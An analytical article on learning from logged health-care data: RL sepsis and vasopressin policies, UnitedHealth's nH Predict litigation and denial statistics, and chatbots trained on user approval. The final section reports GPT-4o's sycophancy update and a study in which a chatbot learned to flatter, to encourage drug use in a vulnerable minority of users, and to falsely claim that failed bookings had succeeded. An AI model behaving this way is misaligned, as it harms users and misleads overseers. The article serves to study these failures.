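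Jeter and colleagues found a sign of this in the AI Clinician paper's own results. In most of the paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest, and that their own policy differed by recommending more vasopressor. This is a fair reply to the charge that the AI Clinician scored well by doing nothing. But their explanation also implies that the method can rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care, and patients whose treatment matches a more active policy could be unrepresentative in other ways. Testing at other hospitals doesn't help much when the same weighting selects the same kinds of patients.

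The finding that patients died least often when their doses matched the recommendations is even weaker. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, and found the same U-shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They also found it for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses were close to almost any policy's recommendations were the healthier ones.

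Researchers can check these methods in a simulator, where they can measure a policy's true performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which a sepsis policy looked good under importance sampling and under a model learned from the data, but did badly when the researchers ran it on simulated patients.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is the least persuasive part of their critique, because they used a different model and a much smaller group of 5,366 patients, and one patient is weak evidence. Komorowski and colleagues noted that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than 10 hours, so a factor missing from the records was probably involved.

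The AI Clinician's developers never claimed it was ready for patients, and in 2019 they called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. No randomised trial of its recommended doses appears to have followed. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used the AI Clinician as the basis for studying how intensive-care clinicians respond to such recommendations. That kind of study can't show whether following the advice would help patients live longer.

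### Inferring the reward from doctors' choices

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward from what doctors do instead of specifying it in advance. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that starts with an estimated reward for each state and calculates how patients would move between states if doctors were pursuing that reward. The program compares this with how patients actually moved and adjusts the estimate repeatedly until the two agree, assuming as little else as possible about how doctors behave.

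The method assumes that doctors' choices are close to the best available. In a common form of this assumption, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to its value. Suppose doctors withhold a drug from 90% of patients in a given state. The program then infers that withholding the drug is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more than giving it. The difference is the same whether the drug is useless for these patients or doctors keep failing to recognise that they need it. A policy trained on the inferred reward will keep withholding the drug. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes.

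Bovenzi and colleagues tried to remove the mistakes first. They inferred a reward from the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, scored every course of treatment by how far it fell short of that reward, discarded the worst half, and inferred the reward again. This should remove decisions that most doctors would not make. But it can't remove an error that most doctors share, because the inferred reward reflects what most doctors do, and it may discard the decisions of the few who were right.

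For low blood pressure, the states with the lowest inferred reward had clearly worse laboratory results, as one would hope. For sepsis, however, patients in the 25 states with the highest inferred reward after pruning were breathing 100% oxygen on average. Doctors give pure oxygen to people who can't manage on less, so either the records or the inferred reward must be misleading. The paper also reports that pruning raised the inferred reward more for Black sepsis patients than for White ones, but nobody has shown that this gain corresponds to better health.

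### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, if the patient needs a high dose. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS and published in *JAMA*, used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. The study covered 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. The training data came from 3,608 of them, at five Californian hospitals, according to a 2025 summary of the same title by ESICM, the European intensive-care society.

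A single yes-or-no decision is a real improvement on 25 doses, since many more patients will have received what the policy advises. Lesnick, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, gives the main differences:

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

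Treatment that agreed with the policy was associated with lower hospital mortality, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, presents this association as causal. The article's wording is more careful, and it quotes a critical-care physician who cautions that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

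Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) examine the study in *ABC’S of AI*. The records lacked several things that affect both treatment and survival, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. One way to judge how much this matters is the E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and death to explain the whole result. Deaths are common here, so an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.90. Writing r for 1/0.90, the E-value is

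r + √(r(r − 1)) ≈ 1.46,

which is the figure Murray and colleagues give. A factor that raised both by 46% would be enough. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would make the result statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Early, well-chosen antibiotics could plausibly be that important.

The reward is also less purely about survival than the AI Clinician's. The policy lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine, so before discounting, 20 reductions would cancel out a death. Murray and colleagues warn that these small rewards could come to dominate, and ask for a version in which they can never outweigh a death. Vasopressin can partly replace norepinephrine, and *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that large trials have confirmed it lets doctors use less norepinephrine. A policy could therefore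 gain points by starting vasopressin even if no extra patient survived. This might partly explain why the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, though the study's tests with other reward weights don't settle the question.

Randomised trials suggest a more modest benefit. The risk ratio for death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04, which includes no effect. VASST, a trial of 778 patients, found no overall survival benefit, though 90-day mortality was lower among less severely ill patients (35.8% against 46.1%). That fits the idea that starting earlier helps, but it is a subgroup result. In another trial, VANISH, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. They started it earlier than the learned policy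 would have, and overall mortality didn't fall. However, VANISH compared two drugs, not two starting times.

The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that compares starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 with starting at 0.4. Each hospital follows one strategy for all its patients and then switches to the other. Both medians in the table fall between these thresholds, so the trial should show whether the policy is right to favour starting earlier. It won't test the policy's advice for individual patients. If early vasopressin does help, a simple rule might capture most of the benefit. OVISS did not test this possibility, because it compared its policy only with rules that start the drug later than guidelines suggest.

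### Rewarding agreement with the care team

Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to language models and to hospital care in general with their system, *CLR-voyance*. They split each patient's record in two at a random point. A language model given both halves wrote a question about what to do next and criteria for marking the answer, based on what the care team did next and how the patient fared. A smaller model answered the question using only the first half. Its reward was the points it earned, including negative points for unsafe suggestions, divided by the total positive points available.

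The criteria give feedback on each decision instead of one result at the end of a stay. But the researchers left out every admission followed by death or readmission within two years, so that the records would show successful care. The reward therefore rests on the assumption that the team's decisions were right because the patient did well, but some patients do well despite a needless scan or a late drug. If a team ordered a needless scan, the model may earn points for suggesting it. The excluded records are also the ones that would best show which decisions go wrong.

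The trained model scored 84.9% on new cases, against 77.8% for GPT-5, an older general model from OpenAI. A higher score was to be expected because the model was trained and graded on the same kind of criteria. Its answers were also nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, which helps when answers are graded for completeness against a checklist. Four physicians helped check the criteria and the grading. A public hospital has used the system to draft notes for more than six months, which shows that it can work at scale. Nagar and colleagues don't report whether any patient did better because of it.

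## Forecasts of nursing-home stays and insurers' coverage decisions

For years, American insurers have routinely used forecasts of how long patients will stay in nursing homes, whereas the learned sepsis policies have mostly remained in research. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of one of the largest insurers, is defending a lawsuit over one forecasting tool.

Older Americans who leave the hospital too weak to manage at home often spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing and rehabilitation. Many of them have a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides Medicare benefits under contract with the government. The company can refuse to pay for the stay or stop paying partway through. Fortune (2022) described insurers hiring firms such as naviHealth, which used data about other patients to help predict how much care someone would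 need. A nursing-home industry representative complained that a plan could determine how long someone stayed, typically without seeing the person.

In July 2019, naviHealth began reviewing nursing-home care for UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth the following year. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict, estimates a patient's length of stay, likely recovery of function, therapy needs, chance of returning to hospital, and need for help after discharge, as well as where similar patients went when they left. Its data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in an advocacy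 newsletter, reports that the database covers about six million patients.

These forecasts reflect how long past patients usually stayed. A stay may have ended because the patient recovered, the family ran out of money, or an insurer stopped paying. A log that records only the number of days doesn't distinguish these reasons, so the forecast can understate need, as spending did in the care-management programme. Some stays were probably too long, since a nursing home has little reason to discharge a paying patient quickly. UnitedHealth points out that Congress expected private plans to control costs. A shorter stay isn't harmful in itself if the patient can manage at home.

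### From a forecast to a limit

Forecast errors are fairly easy to correct in discharge planning. If a care coordinator expects a patient to go home on day 20 and the patient still can't climb stairs, the coordinator can move the date. Errors matter much more when an insurer stops paying on day 20, because the forecast is typically close to an average, and some of the patients it was based on needed longer stays.

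Suppose four patients look identical to a model but need 10, 14, 20 and 36 days of nursing-home care. The best single forecast is their average, 20 days. If the insurer stops paying after 20 days, and later retrains the model on the days it paid for, the limit shortens the long stays in the new data. The short stays don't get longer, because patients who recover early still go home early.

| | Forecast | Days paid for | Average error of the forecast | Needed days not paid for |
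|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 10, 14, 20, 36 | 8 days | 0 |
| Payment stops at the forecast | 20 | 10, 14, 20, 20 | 4 days | 16 |
| After one retraining | 16 | 10, 14, 16, 16 | 2 days | 24 |
| After two retrainings | 14 | 10, 14, 14, 14 | 1 day | 28 |

The forecast seems to get more accurate with each row, while the patients lose more of the care they need. It isn't clear whether naviHealth ever retrained nH Predict on stays that the tool had helped to shorten. But the second row doesn't depend on retraining, because the error halves as soon as staff treat the forecast as a limit.

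Staff may follow the forecast even when no rule requires it, if their managers judge them by it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The reporting originated in an investigation that STAT, a health news outlet, published in November 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* says STAT found that employees were pressured to use the technology to cut costs.

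A 1% margin on a 20-day forecast allows about five hours either way. The target would be easier to meet if it applied to the average of a coordinator's cases, but still hard to meet by chance. Suppose stays vary around an unbiased 20-day forecast with a standard deviation of 10 days. The average for 100 patients will typically miss the forecast by about a day, or 5%, and will fall within 1% only about 16% of the time. A coordinator could meet the target regularly only by influencing when patients left.

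### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict.

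In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth required employees to follow the tool's output instead of using their own clinical judgement, evaluated care coordinators on how closely they followed it, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from it. They list ten stays in which coverage ended within about 19 days, although the patients' own clinicians considered further care necessary. The durations alone don't show whether coverage ended on the day the tool had forecast.

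UnitedHealth denies this. It describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps coordinators arrange home care, safety equipment or other living arrangements in time. The coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, whom the company calls medical directors. UnitedHealth Group says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

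Both accounts could be partly true. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage, though it says the schedule is up to the coordinator's clinical judgement. Patients can lose coverage at these reviews. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage for a patient who still qualifies, a patient reviewed weekly would have a 14% chance of losing it over three weeks, while one reviewed every three days would have a 30% chance. The forecast could therefore affect who loses coverage even if no physician ever looked at it. Coordinators under pressure to match the forecast could also affect who loses coverage, by referring more cases to the physicians once the forecast date arrives. Nobody has yet shown that either happened at naviHealth.

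UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that the physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, but it argued that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. A magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 9, 2026) required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated and paid both coordinators and physicians.

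The order also covers documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must produce its projected savings on claims for care after a hospital stay, records of its internal AI review board, and the names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. It doesn't have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may therefore find out whether staff followed the forecast, but it will be much harder for them to find out whether the forecast was biased. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the court later gave the company an extra month to comply.

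In 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept two contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A victory for either side would therefore not show whether the forecast stays were long enough.

The court has not yet ruled on the merits. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs claim that members overpaid for their insurance. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they objected that UnitedHealth had known of this theory for more than two years. The judge allowed the amendment on September 1. The U.S. District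 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4, UnitedHealth Group denies liability and notes that the court has not certified a class.

### The rise in denials after 2019

The plaintiffs' main statistical evidence is that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. They take the figures from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to the American Hospital Association's *Senate report scrutinizes Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials post acute care services* (2024), the investigation found that all three insurers it covered, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and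 CVS, denied requests for post-acute care far more often than requests for other care.

In the March order, the judge repeated that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge was explaining why the plaintiffs could ask for older documents, and did not find that the tool caused the increase.

UnitedHealthcare got new reviewers, new procedures and the forecasting tool on the same day, July 1, 2019, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. The 2019 figure is also a poor baseline because naviHealth did the reviews for half of that year.

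Most of the rise came after 2020. The American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials*, which summarises the Senate report, gives a rate of 10.9% for that year. Combined with the plaintiffs' figure, this means the rate rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first year and by 11.8 points over the next two. Stricter staff targets could have caused this delayed rise, but so could other software. UnitedHealth notes that the Senate report discusses several other tools, including a model for authorising care automatically.

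CVS's denial rate, by comparison, was stable from 2019 to 2022, even though the number of requests rose by 57.5%. This is some evidence against explanations that would have affected every insurer, such as the disruption of hospitals during the pandemic, but it doesn't show which of the changes at UnitedHealthcare was responsible.

The denial rate also covers all post-acute care, including rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals as well as nursing homes. The Academy describes it as the rate for prior authorisation, in which the insurer approves or refuses care before it begins. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either kind of hospital. Denials can be common without the tool. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), reports that the three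 largest insurers denied requests for both kinds of hospital at some of the highest rates.

A better test would compare UnitedHealthcare's denials for nursing homes with its denials for rehabilitation hospitals, before and after July 2019. The same company took over both kinds of review, but says it used the tool only for nursing homes. If nursing-home denials rose much more, that would be reasonable evidence against the tool, provided nothing else changed for nursing homes alone.

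### What appeals reveal about wrong denials

If a patient appeals and the insurer reverses its decision, the log contains something close to an admission of error. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

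It would be a mistake to conclude that 95% of the denials were wrong. Appeals produce selective labels, because the log shows whether a denial stood up to a second look only for those that somebody challenged. Let u be the unknown share of unappealed denials that the insurers would also have reversed. The share of all denials that were wrong, by the insurers' own later judgement, is then

0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × u = 0.171 + 0.82u.

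From the log alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17.1% (if none of the unappealed denials were wrong) to 99.1% (if all of them were). The remaining 0.9% are denials that insurers upheld on appeal.

Unappealed denials could be wrong often or rarely. People may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which would make unappealed denials more likely to be right than appealed ones. But patients may also fail to appeal because they are confused or exhausted, or have no relative to help with the paperwork, and none of these makes the denial more likely to be right. A reversal is also imperfect evidence that the denial was wrong, because the insurer may have received a document that was missing the first time or decided that the case wasn't worth contesting.

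KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives the inspector general's figures needed to do the same calculation for the other two settings.

| Requested care | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Wrong denials, at least | Wrong denials, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
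| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

The minimum shares of wrong denials are only a few percentage points apart, although the reversal rate for nursing-home denials is more than twice the rate for other denials. The true shares could differ greatly or hardly at all. Even the minimum is a serious problem for patients. If 12% of requests were denied and at least 17.1% of those denials were wrong, insurers wrongly refused at least one request in 49. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average.

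If independent physicians reviewed 200 unappealed denials chosen at random, they could estimate u to within about 7 percentage points. This would narrow the range for nursing homes from 82 points to about 12, though the result would then depend on those physicians' judgement instead of the insurers'.

naviHealth's figures are somewhat worse than average. The company handled half the requests in HHS OIG's study, on behalf of several insurers, and denied 14% of them. Insurers that did their own reviews denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. HHS OIG says this raises concerns about contractors' training and oversight. But the groups may have reviewed different patients, and calculating a range for naviHealth from the 97% figure would require knowing what share of its denials patients appealed.

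None of this is good evidence about nH Predict. The study covers requests for admission, and UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of those reviews since May 2023, more than a year before the data begin. The plaintiffs may dispute this, but if it is correct, the reversals in June 2024 must have another cause. The reversals also suggest that removing a forecast from admission decisions isn't enough to make those decisions reliable.

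The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the original complaint in 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong, so readers can infer almost nothing from the figure about the typical denial. The figure also doesn't measure the model's error, because nH Predict forecasts a number of days, which would have to be compared with the number of days that patients needed.

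An insurer that trained a model on appeals would face the same gap. Suppose it wrongly denies care to 100 patients who have relatives to help them and 100 who live alone. If 30 of the first group and 5 of the second appeal, and all the appeals succeed, the log will contain six times as many errors for the first group. A model trained on these records would direct extra checks to the patients who are already better able to contest a denial. This concern may not be purely theoretical, because one of the tools in the Senate report was a proposed machine-learning system for flagging likely appeals. UnitedHealth Group mentions the system only to argue that it has no place in the lawsuit. Such a system could help patients if the insurer used it to find its own mistakes early, but those who never appeal would benefit least.

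### Medicare's rule on algorithms

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can, as a practical matter, get it only as an inpatient there. The conditions do not include how long similar patients stayed.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued a rule in April 2023 that requires Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end coverage because of that prediction alone. Someone has to reassess the patient's condition before the insurer sends notice that coverage is ending. An algorithm that decides coverage from a larger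 dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances does not comply with the rule.

The rule therefore allows insurers to make forecasts but limits how they use them, which seems right for a tool that may be adequate for planning. UnitedHealth says its physicians already work this way. But the rule is easiest to apply when a forecast is the only reason for a denial. If a forecast only prompts an earlier review, or makes a coordinator more likely to refer a case, a physician still reassesses the patient and the insurer can say it has complied.

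Enforcement also depends on data that the government doesn't regularly collect. HHS OIG recommends that CMS gather records of individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor that handled each one. Those records would allow yearly comparisons between naviHealth and its competitors. Finding out whether a forecast influenced a decision would also require the forecast, the date of each review, and the patient's condition on the day coverage ended.

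## Chatbots trained on users' approval

People who ask a chatbot about their health produce much of the log themselves, whereas insurers produced most of the nursing-home records. Chatbot users tap a thumbs-up or a heart under an answer, type another question or come back the next day, and the company can train its next model on any of these actions.

### How a tap becomes a reward

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text and then adjust it using ratings. They usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

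*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability of a heart, and labelled every answer without one as 0. An answer that a user found useful but didn't react to therefore got the same label as one the user disliked.

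The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. If the share of a user's first-day answers that received hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Retention matters to a company, but it has no consistent relation to health, because a person whose rash has cleared up has no reason to return and an anxious person may come back every day.

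Meta combined the heart reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested two weights for it on real users. The lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%. The paper's introduction says the model kept its helpfulness and safety, but its results show both scores falling, with helpfulness falling further at the higher weight. The heart model also sometimes penalised correct refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. Over-optimising for hearts could produce a model that kept ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

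The safety reward may do little to protect an ordinary patient. Meta used it to score answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and a sincere question about a prescription doesn't resemble those prompts.

Suppose someone taking an antidepressant tells a chatbot that they feel well and want to stop this week. The chatbot could congratulate them on listening to their body, or it could explain that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse and suggest planning it with the prescriber. A user who hoped for agreement will probably rate the first answer higher. The company receives that rating within seconds, but a relapse may take months and usually never appears in its log.

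Let w be the weight on approval, with the remaining weight on a separate judgement of quality. Say the agreeing answer scores 0.9 for approval and 0.4 for quality, and the cautious one 0.3 and 0.8. Training favours the agreeing answer if

0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.3w + 0.8(1 − w),

which is true when w is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.35 the cautious answer wins, and at 0.45 it loses. A developer could make what looks like a small adjustment and reverse the advice.

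A chatbot is sometimes right to agree with a user who wants to stop taking a drug, because the drug may be harming them or no longer needed. But a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish these cases from ones where the user should keep taking it. Approval is also a weak check on facts because, as *MedRiskEval* (2025) notes, users struggle to judge how reliable a medical answer is.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

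The best-documented failure of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training and the release decision in more detail.

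The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. One added a reward calculated from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is much like moving w past the threshold in the medication example.

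Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the current one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

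OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its advice was good. Evaluators made a similar mistake when they judged care-management algorithms by how well the algorithms predicted cost.

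The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The thumbs ratings' contribution to this is less certain than many retellings suggest. In its second account, OpenAI gave only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, and said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account reports training the same model without the new reward, which would have isolated its effect. The episode is strong evidence that tests of approval can miss sycophancy, but the evidence that thumbs ratings caused it is weaker. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher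 quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, to add sycophancy tests, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate rating, because a person who relapsed might regret the advice. But someone who never connects the relapse with the advice would still be satisfied. The new release rule seems more useful, since it lets testers use their judgement to override the logged results.

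### Reported conversations and clinical harm

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an exchange, reported by Bloomberg, between GPT-4o and a user pretending to have an eating disorder. A New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. The blog post that quotes Lowe also mentions a Reddit thread on psychosis that users blamed on ChatGPT, but it calls the accounts anecdotes, and its author would like to know how often this really happens.

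The eating-disorder exchange is good evidence of what the model would write to a patient, but no patient was involved. The other reports concern people who may have come to real harm, but hidden confounding makes the cause hard to establish. Someone entering a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night and get worse whether or not it encourages them. To show that the chatbot caused clinical harm, an investigator would need to know how ill the person was beforehand, what they did afterwards, and what happened to similar people who got different answers. OpenAI's accounts describe risks to mental health, such as emotional over-reliance and impulsive behaviour, but give no count of people harmed.

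### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on approval could do in a worse case. A language model, rather than real people, played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

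One setting resembled therapy. Users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave a good rating if the chatbot supported what they wanted to do. The chatbot almost never gave this support at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft.

In that version every user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made most users reward sound advice and left a minority "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. It identified them from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The researchers report that the result didn't rely on describing these users as gullible.

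A small minority is enough because the chatbot doesn't have to compromise between the groups. Its average reward is

0.98 × (approval from most users) + 0.02 × (approval from gameable users),

and if it can tell the groups apart, it can raise the second term without lowering the first. Ordinary checks would also tend to miss the problem. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

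The safeguards had mixed results. Williams and colleagues first added standard safety examples to the training data, making up as much as 75% of it, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. Even without this safeguard, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model, and they showed none when 2% of users were gameable.

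Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, and without a filter it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped making this claim and began talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

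This early result has limits. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful agreement, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect a model in training, but not how many real people would give them. The 2% figure is an assumption. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the models were small by current standards, although the researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

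### What real ratings have shown since

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, published about half a year later, used real people, and its most visible effect was a mild one, a more positive and bubbly chatbot. However, the researchers weren't looking for harmful advice to a small minority of users, and an average rate of hearts wouldn't show it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot without reading them individually. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but they were concentrated in personal subjects, including healthcare and wellness.

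The researchers then examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for such effects had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored answers with more of this potential higher, so adding those aims didn't reliably remove the problem.

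These findings support the worry about training on approval, with qualifications. The software mostly assessed whether a conversation could harm a person, not whether it did. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and some may want to be told what to do. There was some direct evidence of regret from users who sent messages the chatbot had written and later wished they had trusted their own intuition. Sharma and colleagues did not measure anyone's health or test whether Claude had learned to treat susceptible users differently, which was the most alarming result of the 2024 simulation.

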